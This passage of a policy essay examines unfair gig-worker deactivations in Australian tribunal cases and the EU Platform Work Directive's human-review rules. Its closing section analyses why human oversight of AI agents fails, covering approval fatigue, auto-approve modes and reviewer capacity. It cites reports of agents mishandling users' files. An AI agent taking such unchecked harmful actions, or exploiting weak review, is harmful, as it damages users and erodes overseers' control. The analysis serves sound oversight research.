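A driver's complaint history has a similar problem. If one trip in 2,000 leads to a false or mistaken complaint, an honest driver would collect an average of 3.5 such complaints in 7,000 trips and ten in 20,000. A platform should therefore compare a driver's rate of complaints with that of others who work similar hours, and check whether the complaints describe the same behaviour.

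### A reply that Amazon may not have read

Gopal Bandameeda delivered parcels for Amazon Flex, whose couriers use their own vehicles. In April 2025 he stepped into a customer's house, left an envelope on a table and photographed it. The customer, who was out, saw the photo and complained. The Fair Work Commission's *Gopal Bandameeda v Amazon Commercial Services Pty Ltd* (2025) describes what followed.

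Amazon suspended Bandameeda at 11.46 am on 7 April and gave him 48 hours to respond. He replied in under two hours. His English was limited, so he gave Amazon his wife's and a friend's phone numbers, but Amazon called neither. It sent the final notice at 8.56 the next morning, 21 hours after suspending him. He then asked for "a chance to talk to you" and complained that he was getting automatic replies.

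Commissioner Allison was not satisfied that a person had considered Bandameeda's response. Amazon had decided quickly, asked no follow-up questions and left his explanation out of its final notice. Its witness, a company lawyer, could say only that he had learned that the team reviewed Bandameeda's history and the evidence against him. The timing and the emails are better evidence of a nominal review than a vague job description, because they show how little Amazon did with the reply.

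Bandameeda told the tribunal that the front door was open and that a man inside had told him to drop the envelope there. The day was windy, and people could see the doorstep from the street. Amazon's ban on entering homes was a bullet point in a document of about ten pages, linked from its terms of service. The customer had told Amazon that his mother might have been at home, and then asked it to stop investigating.

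The Commissioner believed Bandameeda and ordered Amazon to reactivate him, 251 days after the deactivation. Part of that delay came from a dispute over his late application. A phone call in April could have revealed most of his explanation.

### Getting the account and the pay back

A claim can achieve little for a driver if the platform restores the account without paying the driver before the tribunal rules. Uber tried to do this with Mohammad Hotak, who had a 4.99 rating after more than 6,000 trips. In March 2025 a rider accused him of threatening passengers with a baseball bat. Hotak said the passengers had assaulted him after he told them to stop using drugs in his car. He had called the emergency number and reported the incident to the police.

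Uber deactivated Hotak's account on 8 April, after he had given his explanation by phone and in writing. It restored the account on 19 May, two weeks after the tribunal served his claim on the company, so the claim, rather than his explanation, seems to have led Uber to reinstate him. Uber then argued that there was nothing left for the tribunal to order. It brought no witnesses and accepted that it couldn't show it had followed the Code.

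The Full Bench rejected Uber's argument because accepting it could encourage "tactical reinstatements to avoid scrutiny or accountability". The Transport Workers' Union, which represented Hotak, says in *Fair Work Commission orders lost pay in landmark victory* (2025) that he was the first worker to win both an unfair deactivation case and lost pay under the new law.

The tribunal calculates lost pay like this:

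lost pay = usual earnings while blocked − replacement earnings − expenses saved

Uber made a similar argument in the Fair Work Commission case *Tanzeel Ur Rehman v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026). It had deactivated an Uber Eats worker over a failed background check and restored his account 67 days later. It did not dispute that the deactivation was unfair. He had earned an average of $504.87 a week, so he had lost about $4,800 before deductions. This time Uber had copied most of the Full Bench's terms into its reactivation message, but the tribunal still ordered it to pay.

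The Full Bench's order also counts the time Hotak was locked out as time worked. Otherwise, a long block could interrupt the six months of regular work that a driver needs to qualify, which would let a platform restore the account and remove the driver again the next day.

### Does the tribunal put passengers at risk?

Anwar Al Hussein's case raises a more serious concern. In May 2025 the police asked Uber for information about a complaint from one of his passengers. Uber called the account holder, who had booked the trip for a friend. The account holder said the friend had texted that the driver hugged and kissed her.

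According to the Fair Work Commission's *Anwar Kareem Al Hussein v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), Uber brought no evidence from the friend. Its staff asked Al Hussein only about "unwanted sexual contact", without mentioning a kiss. He denied it and later asked three times for the discussion that the Code guarantees, but nobody called him. An Uber manager attributed this to "purely a systems error".

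Uber's location data showed the driver at the drop-off for 21 minutes after the trip ended. He told the tribunal that he had been waiting for another job, but Uber had never asked him about it. Uber also cited three older complaints, including one from a rider in 2019 who said the driver had asked for a kiss. Uber had investigated that complaint at the time and restored his account with a warning. Commissioner Sloan would not use the 2019 complaint to support the similar one from 2025 without better evidence of what happened in 2025, though many passengers would find two such complaints worrying.

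The Commissioner ordered Uber to reactivate him but stressed that the riders' concerns might have been legitimate. The ruling shows that Uber failed to prove the accusation, which doesn't mean the passenger invented it.

In a similar case, a passenger reported in May 2025 that Shahid Mansoor had masturbated while driving her. She hadn't seen it, but inferred it from his movements, breathing and use of tissues. Mansoor denied it and said he often had to adjust his seatbelt. In *Shahid Mansoor v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025), the Fair Work Commission accepted that Uber was right to suspend him without a warning. But the notices that followed cited two complaints from 2018 and never mentioned the new accusation. The Commission also found that Uber had failed to prove serious misconduct (Robbie, 2025, *Uber driver reinstated after dismissal over alleged on-the-job masturbation*).

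The concern grew in 2026 as more drivers won. *Uber ordered to reinstate driver accused of dangerous driving* (Sadler, 2026) describes a driver who won because Uber gave him too little information and investigated poorly. *Remuneration and reactivation for driver after Uber failed to handle misconduct complaints* (McNamara, August 2026) reports that another driver returned despite more than 15 safety and conduct complaints. If some of these drivers did what the riders alleged, passengers are bearing the risk of Uber's procedural mistakes.

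Uber responds that riders must be able to report misconduct without appearing at a hearing, or fewer will report it. Lyft made a similar argument in New York. This is a good reason not to force a victim to testify, but it doesn't explain why Uber's own staff didn't appear. In Al Hussein's case, the Commissioner expected to hear at least from the employee who had called the account holder. Khan's first complaint shows that written messages and trip data can be enough evidence.

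The government's legislation already lets platforms protect passengers in several ways, including suspending a driver immediately and withholding details that might put someone at risk. Uber has treated the power to withhold details as a general right to privacy, but Commissioner Sloan pointed out in Khan's case that the Code refers to safety and security. Telling a driver when a trip took place may identify the rider, so the platform has to judge the danger in each case.

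A platform that follows the Code also needs only reasonable grounds, so it can remove a driver over a credible accusation of assault without proving it. Platforms in effect get an easier test in return for following a fair procedure. That suits serious accusations, where keeping a guilty driver could do far more harm than removing an innocent one. If the platform breaks the Code, however, the *Briginshaw* principle makes the most serious accusations the hardest to prove.

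The tribunal's limited remedies make this worse. It can't award compensation instead of reactivation, and it can order lost pay only alongside reactivation. When the platform has treated a driver unfairly but the tribunal doubts he is safe, it must either send him back to work or leave him with nothing. If it could award money alone, it could compensate him without putting passengers at risk.

### The decisions so far

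These are the 17 cases, including those in which the tribunal did not rule on fairness. Rulings known only from summaries or news reports appear under the publisher's or reporter's name.

| Case | Ground | Result for worker | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotak v Uber | Alleged threat with a bat | Won | Uber offered no proof and broke the Code |
| Mansoor v Uber | Alleged sexual misconduct | Won | No proof; notices omitted the accusation |
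| Al Hussein v Uber | Alleged hugging and kissing | Won | Third-hand evidence; no discussion |
| Warraich v Uber | Alleged discrimination | Won | Vague accusations; no evidence from reviewers |
| Bandameeda v Amazon | Entering a home | Won | No valid reason; no proof that a person considered his reply |
| Khan v Uber Eats | Two complaints of sexual misconduct | Won | Uber proved only the older complaint |
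| Rehman v Uber Eats | Failed background check | Won lost pay | Uber did not defend the deactivation |
| Sadler | Dangerous driving, inappropriate behaviour | Won | Too little information; poor investigation |
| McNamara | Over 15 complaints | Won | Uber did not follow the Code |
| FairWork Mate, 2026 FWCFB 129 | Four complaints | Lost | Uber followed the Code |
| FairWork Mate, 2026 FWC 2442 | Payment outside the app | Lost | Uber followed the Code |
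| FairWork Mate, 2026 FWC 2724 | Three driving complaints | Lost | Tribunal dismissed the claim of unfairness |
| FairWork Mate, 2026 FWC 2919 | Reports of substance abuse | Lost | Deactivation was not unfair |
| FairWork Mate's *2025 FWC 2275* (2025) | Low customer rating | Lost | Uber broke the Code, but not unfairly |
| FairWork Mate, 2025 FWC 1578 | Not considered | Lost | Under six months' regular work |
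| FairWork Mate, 2026 FWC 2729 | Not considered | Lost | Five days short of six months |
| FairWork Mate, 2026 FWC 3061 | Not considered | Lost | Deactivation predated the scheme |

Workers won nine of the 14 cases that got past the entry conditions. These cases are few and probably unrepresentative, since journalists are more likely to report a surprising reinstatement than a routine dismissal. The reversal rate is therefore weak evidence of how often Australian platforms make mistakes.

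Case numbers give a rough idea of how many workers apply. Hotak's first application, on 9 April 2025, was number 38 for the year, Khan's was number 185 on 1 August, and Rehman's was number 384 on 30 December. If the tribunal numbers applications in order, it received about 40 a month between April and December. Some workers apply twice, as Hotak did, and others settle or give up. Official totals for applications, settlements and orders would show how unusual these 17 cases are.

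Uber may also have improved its procedures. Apart from Rehman, the drivers who won and whose deactivation dates are known were deactivated between April and July 2025. Three of the drivers who lost were deactivated between September and November, around the time of the early rulings against Uber. But the cases are too few to be sure, and the drivers faced different accusations.

The Full Bench noted that most applicants represent themselves. Warraich and Al Hussein both did so and won, which suggests that when the platform has to prove its case, a driver can succeed without the legal help that Seattle provided. They waited 152 and 136 days from deactivation to a ruling, longer than Seattle's median of 111 days without access, although the Seattle figure includes cases that settled.

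The record is much less informative about algorithms. Twelve of the 14 cases that got past the entry conditions began with complaints or reports about the worker's conduct, which employees handled at least in part. These cases show more about how platforms investigate accusations and listen to workers than about how accurately software detects wrongdoing. Rehman's background check might have involved an automated error, but Uber didn't contest the case, so the tribunal didn't need to determine whether it had.

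The case closest to an automated ground is that of Rahul Kumar, an Uber Eats courier deactivated for a low rating. According to FairWork Mate, the tribunal was not satisfied that Uber had followed the Code but still dismissed his claim, which it could do because a worker has to establish unfairness as well as a breach. A rating is also easier to verify than a fraud score, since anyone with the individual scores can recalculate the average. If a platform broke the Code when deactivating a worker over a fraud score, it would have to prove that the worker probably committed fraud to defend the deactivation, however high the score was.

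## What does the EU Platform Work Directive require, and would it have caught these errors?

Australia's tribunal can order a platform to restore an account. Deactivated drivers in the European Union have mostly had to rely on general privacy law, which has led to rulings and fines but few restored accounts. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, adds rules written for platforms. As a directive, it sets out what member states' national laws must achieve. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass those laws, and only four of the 27 met the deadline.

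The Directive's chapter on algorithmic management covers software that takes or supports decisions with a significant effect on workers. It is much broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions made entirely by automated means. If someone at the platform carefully reviews a flag and then closes the account, Article 22 does not apply, but most of the Directive's rules on algorithmic management do. Those rules also protect self-employed workers, though less fully than employees.

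### What changed in the negotiations

The European Commission proposed the Directive in December 2021. Its draft required platforms to monitor the effects of automated decisions and explain them, and the final text added a requirement that a person make the decision to close an account. The final text also gives every platform two weeks to answer a request for review, whereas the draft gave them one week and let countries allow smaller companies two.

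Most of the public argument was about whether platform workers are employees. Under Article 5, courts must presume that they are if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work, and the platform must then prove otherwise. The ETF, a federation of European transport unions, wrote that platforms had formed new lobby groups and commissioned studies warning of massive job losses.

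Negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023, but the member states' representatives did not endorse it. According to European Sources Online, they rejected a second deal in February 2024 and then approved the same text on 11 March, so the oversight rules did not change between those two votes. When governments adopted the Directive in October, only Germany abstained, because its coalition was split (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026).

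### A person has to decide

Article 10(5) of the Directive requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any decision that does equivalent harm. This addresses the suspensions made without human involvement that the Dutch data protection authority described when it fined Uber. The rule covers blocks of any length. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court considered Uber's temporary blocks too brief to matter under Article 22, an argument that would fail under the Directive.

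The rule may also apply to Foodinho's scoring system, which let couriers with low scores keep their accounts but blocked them from the best shifts. Under the Directive's preamble, which courts use to interpret the articles, restricting an account includes limiting access to work assignments. If courts follow that definition, a person would have to make the decision before a courier lost shifts because of a low score. Platforms will probably argue that ranking couriers is an ordinary way of distributing work.

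The article makes no exception for emergencies or trivial cases. An employee would have to approve a block even for an expired licence, although a person adds very little to checking a date. The delay is more serious when an account has been stolen, because a stranger could be picking up passengers while the flag awaits review. Australia's Code deals with this by letting platforms suspend first in some cases and hear the worker afterwards. A European platform would need staff on duty at all hours to approve suspensions.

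That is expensive but possible for a large company. Suppose that a platform gets 1,000 flags a day and gives each one ten minutes:

1,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts

The cost would tempt a platform to give each flag 30 seconds instead, which would need only one or two people.

### A person who always agrees

Article 10(5) sets no standard for how carefully the person must decide. An employee who approves every flag has literally made each decision. Courts may well read the rule more strictly, since the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to accept symbolic reviews under the GDPR. But drivers may have to litigate the question again in each country.

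Article 10(2) of the Directive comes closer to addressing the problem. It requires platforms to employ enough people with the competence, training and authority to oversee their automated systems, including the authority to override decisions. Platforms cannot dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise these people for doing their job. This protection could matter a lot, because reviewers will soon clear fewer flags if their managers complain about every one they clear.

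But the article expressly applies these qualifications and protections only to the staff who oversee and evaluate the system, not to the employees who decide individual deactivations. A platform could employ a small, well-trained oversight team and leave the daily decisions to hurried contractors. National lawmakers could close this gap by adding one sentence that extends the same qualifications and protections to both groups.

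Article 21 would help drivers prove that a review was nominal. It requires that national courts be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, with measures to protect its secrecy. A court could order a platform to disclose how many flags its reviewers had cleared, a figure that was missing in the Amsterdam case. However, the Directive does not require platforms to keep that count.

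### Limits on data

Article 7 bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations. Platforms also cannot collect data about workers who are neither working nor offering to work, or use data to infer details such as ethnicity, health or union membership. These limits protect privacy, but they would have prevented few of the known errors, because platforms could still lawfully use a faulty GPS reading taken during a delivery or a late delivery time.

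The article still lets a platform compare a courier's selfie with that courier's own profile photo if privacy law allows it, so the type of check that Pa Edrissa Manjang failed remains possible. It bans platforms from identifying someone by comparing their face with a database of other people's faces. The ban applies from the start of recruitment, so it could stop platforms from searching old selfies to catch deactivated workers who sign up again. Honest workers would face one less source of false matches, but people removed for violence might find it easier to return under another name.

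Article 8 requires platforms to assess the privacy risks of their systems, ask workers and their representatives for their views, and give the assessment to employees' representatives. This consultation might have caught the problem with Uber's McFly rule, which combined suspicious logins with an old failed photo check. A representative could have asked why a failed check never expired, but only if Uber had described the rule in enough detail.

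### Reasons for a deactivation

The Directive requires explanations at several points. Under Article 9, a platform must tell workers by their first working day which automated systems it uses, the main factors those systems take into account and how much each factor counts. It must also list the grounds on which it may restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Workers' representatives get a more detailed version, as do workers and authorities who ask for it.

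Article 11(1) requires the platform to give written reasons for a deactivation no later than the day it takes effect. The worker can also ask for an explanation and discuss the facts with a named contact, who must have the competence, training and authority for that role. The support agents who received Manjang's messages couldn't see the records of his photo checks, so they probably wouldn't meet this standard.

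These rights apply whenever an automated system supported the decision. That removes the circular requirement the Amsterdam drivers faced, and even the fourth Uber driver would have been entitled to an explanation.

The same wording leaves a gap for customer complaints, which started most of the Australian cases. If a passenger reports a driver and an employee handles the report without software, the platform can argue that Article 11 doesn't apply. If that argument succeeded, the platform would owe the driver fewer reasons because it had used less software, which would be odd. The driver could reply that software had supported the decision by sorting the complaint or checking the passenger's history, but would need to know that it had.

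The Directive also does not say how specific the first written reasons must be. Article 11 requires a reply to a request for review to be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", but does not apply that standard to the original notice. A platform might at first tell a driver only that they had broken its community guidelines, then wait two weeks to give the date of the trip. By then the driver's dashcam could have recorded over the footage.

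The Directive also has no general rule that a platform must hear the worker before it decides. The discussion under Article 11 comes after the decision, so a platform would not break that article by closing an account without hearing the driver first, as Uber apparently did in Amsterdam. National dismissal law may require a hearing, but usually only for employees. Australia's Code and Seattle's law both give workers a chance to respond to a proposed permanent deactivation, at least in ordinary cases.

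Some self-employed drivers could lose the rights in Article 11. The article excludes "business users" as defined in Regulation 2019/1150, an EU law on how online platforms treat the businesses that sell through them. That law has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints. Platforms have long described their drivers as independent businesses, so they have an incentive to claim this exclusion. The human-decision rule in Article 10(5) would still apply.

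### Two weeks to answer, two weeks to correct

Under Article 11(2), a worker or, where national law allows, a representative can ask the platform to review its decision. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks of receiving the request, whereas Manjang and many of the Seattle drivers waited months.

Article 11(3) then requires the platform to correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". That decision is the original deactivation, so the correction period starts before the two-week period for replying to a review request, and the gap grows the longer the worker waits to ask. If a platform blocks a courier on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March, the platform has until 24 March to reply, but its deadline for correcting the mistake was 15 March.

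A court would probably still require a platform to lift an unlawful block after the deadline for lifting it had passed. But the wording leaves room for needless disputes, which countries could avoid by also setting a deadline for correction that runs from the worker's request. Article 26 lets them adopt rules more favourable to workers.

A fast answer can also be wrong. Amazon rejected Gopal Bandameeda's explanation within a day, but could not show the Australian tribunal that anyone had considered it. The duty to substantiate a reply might have helped the Gambian couple in Seattle more. When they sent a corrected inspection form, the company dismissed it by saying its decision was final. A platform in the EU would have to explain why the corrected form made no difference.

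A more serious limit is that the duty to correct a decision applies only when the decision infringes the worker's rights. The preamble gives labour rights, data protection and freedom from discrimination as examples. **The Directive does not require a platform to have a valid reason for a deactivation**, and it sets no standard of proof. A competent employee could examine a fraud flag, explain the decision promptly and still be wrong about the driver. The driver could argue that the platform had used inaccurate personal data, which the GDPR prohibits, but a mistaken judgement about intent is harder to challenge that way.

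National law usually protects employees from unfair dismissal, so the presumption of employment in Article 5 could help an innocent driver more than the whole chapter on algorithms. The presumption applies only to the period from 2 December 2026 and can't help with earlier deactivations.

When a platform refuses to correct its mistake, the worker needs outside review. Article 18 requires countries to provide "timely, effective and impartial dispute resolution" and adequate compensation when a platform infringes rights under the Directive. Each country chooses the court or tribunal, the cost, the time limits and whether a worker can return to the app while the case continues. One country could set up a tribunal like Australia's, while another could leave drivers in the ordinary courts for years. Article 19 requires countries to let unions bring or support cases, which should help workers who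 can't afford a lawyer.

Data protection authorities will enforce Articles 7 to 11 as far as they concern personal data, and they can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum. The Directive gives them clearer rules but sets no deadline for investigations, so another case could take as long as the French drivers' complaint did.

### Evaluations every two years

Appeals don't reveal mistakes that nobody contests. Article 10(1) of the Directive addresses this by requiring platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how individual decisions made or supported by software affect workers. If an evaluation finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent more such decisions, which can mean changing the software or no longer using it. Article 11(3) requires the same steps after a successful request for review, so one courier's case could lead a platform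 to fix a faulty rule for everyone. Few of the appeals and court cases in other countries have achieved this.

However, a faulty rule that wrongly blocked 20 drivers a week from the day after one evaluation could affect about 2,000 drivers before the next evaluation was due two years later.

The Directive also lets the platform choose how to evaluate its systems. A good evaluation would include an independent check of a random sample of deactivations, but a platform could instead report that most workers were satisfied with the app. The platform must involve employees' representatives in the evaluation, and Article 13 lets them bring in an expert when it plans to introduce or substantially change an automated system. The platform pays the expert if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Representatives of self-employed workers have no role in the evaluation and can only see its results.

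Platforms don't have to publish those results or include any particular figures in them. They must give the results to employees' representatives, and to workers and authorities who ask. Article 17 separately requires platforms to report how many people work through them and on what terms and, on request, those people's hours and average income. It doesn't mention deactivations, appeals or reinstatements, so an authority that wanted to calculate a deactivation rate would still have to ask for the number of deactivations.

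Workers may be able to fill part of the gap themselves. Article 9(6) requires platforms to give workers free tools for exporting the data their work generates, including ratings and reviews, and to send it directly to a third party if the worker asks. These exports could replace the sometimes unreliable account connections in the FareShare trial. Article 20 also requires a private channel for workers to contact one another, so couriers who fail the same check could find out that others failed it too.

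### Which countries met the deadline

Until a country passes its own law, a driver there generally can't use the Directive to sue a private company such as Uber. Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia passed the necessary laws on time, according to EUobserver figures reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consulting employers and unions or had published plans.

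In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) counted only three countries the day before the deadline, not including Lithuania, and found that eight had not published a draft. In early November, Kowalik (2026) noted in *Polska zmaga się z unijną dyrektywą o pracy platformowej* that Poland's draft had appeared only after many months of waiting. Interia's *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary* (2026) confirmed that Poland had missed the deadline.

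| Country | Position at the deadline |
|---|---|
| Estonia, Italy, Lithuania, Slovakia | Had adopted the required laws |
| Cyprus, Malta | Already had rules on platform workers' employment status |
| Bulgaria, Czechia, Sweden | Met parts of the Directive |
| France | Drafting a law; the labour minister had said it would be late |
| Poland | Had a draft but missed the deadline |
| Hungary | Missed the deadline |
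| Denmark, Germany | Had published no draft |

The rules in Cyprus and Malta concern employment status, so they don't necessarily require a person to decide on a deactivation. Passing a law on time also doesn't guarantee that the law is good. Italy will be an early test, because its data protection authority has twice found similar failures at Foodinho.

*Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports unions' warnings that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws when they implement the Directive. Under Article 26, the Directive is not a valid ground for reducing the general level of protection that platform workers already have, but a government could still say it was changing its labour law for other reasons.

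On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged countries to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). It can also take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice. Simet and Bacciarelli note that the court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for being late to implement a directive on whistle-blowers. That is about 40 cents per resident, which is unlikely to make a divided government hurry. Spain's fine for delaying a directive on work-life balance was €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day. The daily charge adds up to about €7.2 million a year, which gives a government more reason to finish.

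### The Digital Omnibus and Article 22

For drivers in the other 23 countries, the GDPR is still the main protection against automated deactivation, and the EU is considering whether to loosen it. The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the exception in Article 22 for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract. A driver can currently argue that automation wasn't necessary because an employee could have decided just as effectively. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) explains that under the proposal, showing that a human could have made the decision would no longer be enough.

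Turki describes a European Trade Union Institute study that applied the proposed changes to four past cases, including the Amsterdam deactivation case. The researchers, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, concluded that the changes would have strengthened Uber's position. Uber could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even if people could have done the work. That seems right, and Uber would not have had to rely on its poorly documented human reviews. It might still have lost because the exception comes with safeguards, and Uber had not shown that three of the drivers could respond.

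The proposal could also make evidence harder to get. A company could resist an access request by arguing that the worker wanted the data for something other than data protection, such as an employment dispute. Ola's similar argument in Amsterdam might have succeeded under the new wording, and the French drivers could have faced the same objection.

The Commission presents the package as a simplification and estimates that it could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers the whole package, so it is weak evidence of the value of changing Article 22. *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) quotes Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection and justice, as saying that simplification "does not mean deregulation". One reasonable argument for clearer wording is that a person could in principle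 make almost any decision that software makes, so almost no automated decision would qualify for the contract exception under a very strict test of necessity.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that automated decisions could become the default in employment, with human intervention reduced to a formality. This worry is realistic, given the record of nominal review. If a company no longer has to show why a person couldn't make the decision, it has less reason to pay for careful reviewers.

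The amendment may not survive. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have removed the changes to Article 22 from its first compromise text. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, criticised the Council for retreating from simplification. The Council revised its text again in May and settled its position on 21 October. White describes that position's main points on personal data, AI training and cookies but doesn't mention Article 22, so it is unclear whether the old wording stayed. The Commission's version could also return once negotiations with Parliament begin.

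The Directive would limit the amendment's harm to platform workers. Its human-decision rule adds to the GDPR and does not depend on Article 22, so in any country that had implemented the rule, a person would still have to make the decision to suspend a courier. The amendment would matter more in countries that are late to implement the Directive, and for people outside platform work, such as warehouse employees.

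Another part of the Omnibus could hurt self-employed drivers. The proposal's full title, given in a consultation document from the Council of the EU (2026), includes the repeal of Regulation 2019/1150, the law to which Article 11 of the Directive leaves the protection of "business users". Unless the final text preserves the relevant rules, these drivers could lose their right to reasons and a complaint procedure under the Regulation without gaining it under the Directive.

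Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows solely automated decisions with serious effects if the organisation informs people and lets them contest the decision and have a human intervene. The Act keeps tighter limits for sensitive data.

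## Do these findings carry over to AI agents?

The Platform Work Directive and most plans for overseeing AI agents rely on people to catch software's mistakes. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running code or ordering goods from a website. The Amsterdam court found that Uber's human reviews were largely symbolic. That finding is much more relevant to agents if people in general are bad at checking software's output than if the cause was specific to Uber, such as thin staffing.

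### Do people defer to software in other jobs?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. A fraud reviewer who upholds a flag that the trip records contradict may be showing this bias. But a reviewer who usually agrees with the software isn't necessarily biased, because the records may support the flags they uphold.

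Researchers documented the problem before AI agents existed. In a 2019 experiment described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. In 2022 Ben Green criticised policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, arguing that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them and that the requirement can make faulty software look acceptable.

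The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more recent randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if a correction took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Platforms control how much effort a correction takes. If a reviewer can uphold a flag with one click but has to write a paragraph to clear it, more innocent drivers will lose their accounts.

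*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Participants made an identification themselves and then received advice, some of it from AI. In one group, 9.0% dropped their own answer for a wrong AI recommendation, compared with 3.9% in the other. These rates look low, perhaps because the participants had already committed to an answer. A platform's reviewer usually opens a file because the software has flagged it, and so sees the accusation before forming a judgment. Platforms could test whether reviewers catch more mistakes when they read the trip records before seeing the score.

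The type of reviewer also seems to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all tested experts on tasks that suited their expertise. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. These workers judged things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and had little reason to check a recommendation because they earned more by finishing sooner.

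Weak review is therefore common but not inevitable. The survey supports Uber's case a little, since the members of the company's risk team were specialists doing their normal job. But specialists also need a reason to be careful, and a fraud reviewer may get very little feedback. If an innocent driver gives up without appealing, the reviewer never learns of the mistake.

### Approving an agent's actions

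Many agents pause and ask their user to approve an action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes one example, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

These requests often fail in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, or 36%. In 80 reports, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything automatically. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the request contained too little information for the user to make a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever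 code the script contains.

Carelessness alone doesn't explain why users switched off the requests, since they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of them in a session. Researchers call the loss of attention caused by so many requests "approval fatigue". Anthropic and Perplexity both identify it as a core weakness of human approval, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. But like the surveys of deactivated drivers, the 290 reports come from cases that went wrong, so they can't show how many accidents the requests prevented.

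People may also fail to notice that they have stopped checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with a study of how 12 people used AI in everyday life. Participants could describe paying less attention, but didn't always recognise it while it was happening. The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent whose output was correct, visibly broken, or wrong with no sign of the error on the screen. They tracked where participants looked and recorded physiological signals, which are better evidence of attention than participants' own accounts. A fraud reviewer could likewise honestly testify that they had checked every file, and be mistaken.

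Supervision did help in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or defaults that favour the seller. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent. They often did this by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which is a sensible way to avoid a bad purchase but leaves the task unfinished. A fraud reviewer who cleared every puzzling flag would similarly protect innocent drivers but let more fraudsters through. Participants also concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

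*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, in which agents performed better when a person could steer them than when they worked alone. That person usually has information the agent lacks, because they know what they want. Uber's reviewers had no such advantage unless they talked to the driver.

### How many cases can one reviewer check?

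*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) imagines two systems that pass risky actions to a human reviewer. One passes on five actions a day and the other 500. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer has:

minutes per case = 480 ÷ cases a day

In eight hours, a reviewer can spend 96 minutes on each action from a system that submits five for review, but only 58 seconds on each from a system that submits 500. The paper argues that the second system can be less safe, even though a person sees more of what it does, because a tired reviewer starts approving everything.

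An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and 20 of them are mistakes. A reviewer with about one minute per action catches 5% of the mistakes they review, while a reviewer with almost ten minutes catches 80%. Neither rejects a correct action. The company can send the reviewer all 500 actions, 50 picked at random, or the 50 its software rates riskiest, which include 15 of the mistakes.

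| Actions reviewed | Minutes per case | Mistakes included | Mistakes caught | Share overturned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 500 | about 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 50 at random | 9.6 | 2 | 1.6 | 3.2% |
| The 50 riskiest | 9.6 | 15 | 12 | 24% |

Reviewing a random 50 catches slightly more mistakes than glancing at all 500. This assumes that a one-minute look catches 5% of the mistakes. If it caught more than 8%, glancing at all 500 would catch more than the random sample, but it would have to catch more than 60% to do better than reviewing the riskiest 50.

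The last column shows how statistics that a company might publish could mislead. An outsider who learned that reviewers overturn 0.2% of actions could conclude that the agent is nearly always right, when 4% of its actions are mistakes. The random sample gives a much better estimate, 3.2%, which is a little low because the reviewer misses one mistake in five.

Microsoft favours having people review only the actions that are high-impact or that the system is uncertain about, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The example supports this, but only if the software is good at recognising its own doubtful actions. Five of the 20 mistakes fall outside the riskiest 50, so no one would review them. A company that reviewed mainly the riskiest actions, plus a small random sample, would catch most of the mistakes that reviewing only the riskiest would catch,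 and would also find out what that approach misses.

### How an agent differs from fraud software

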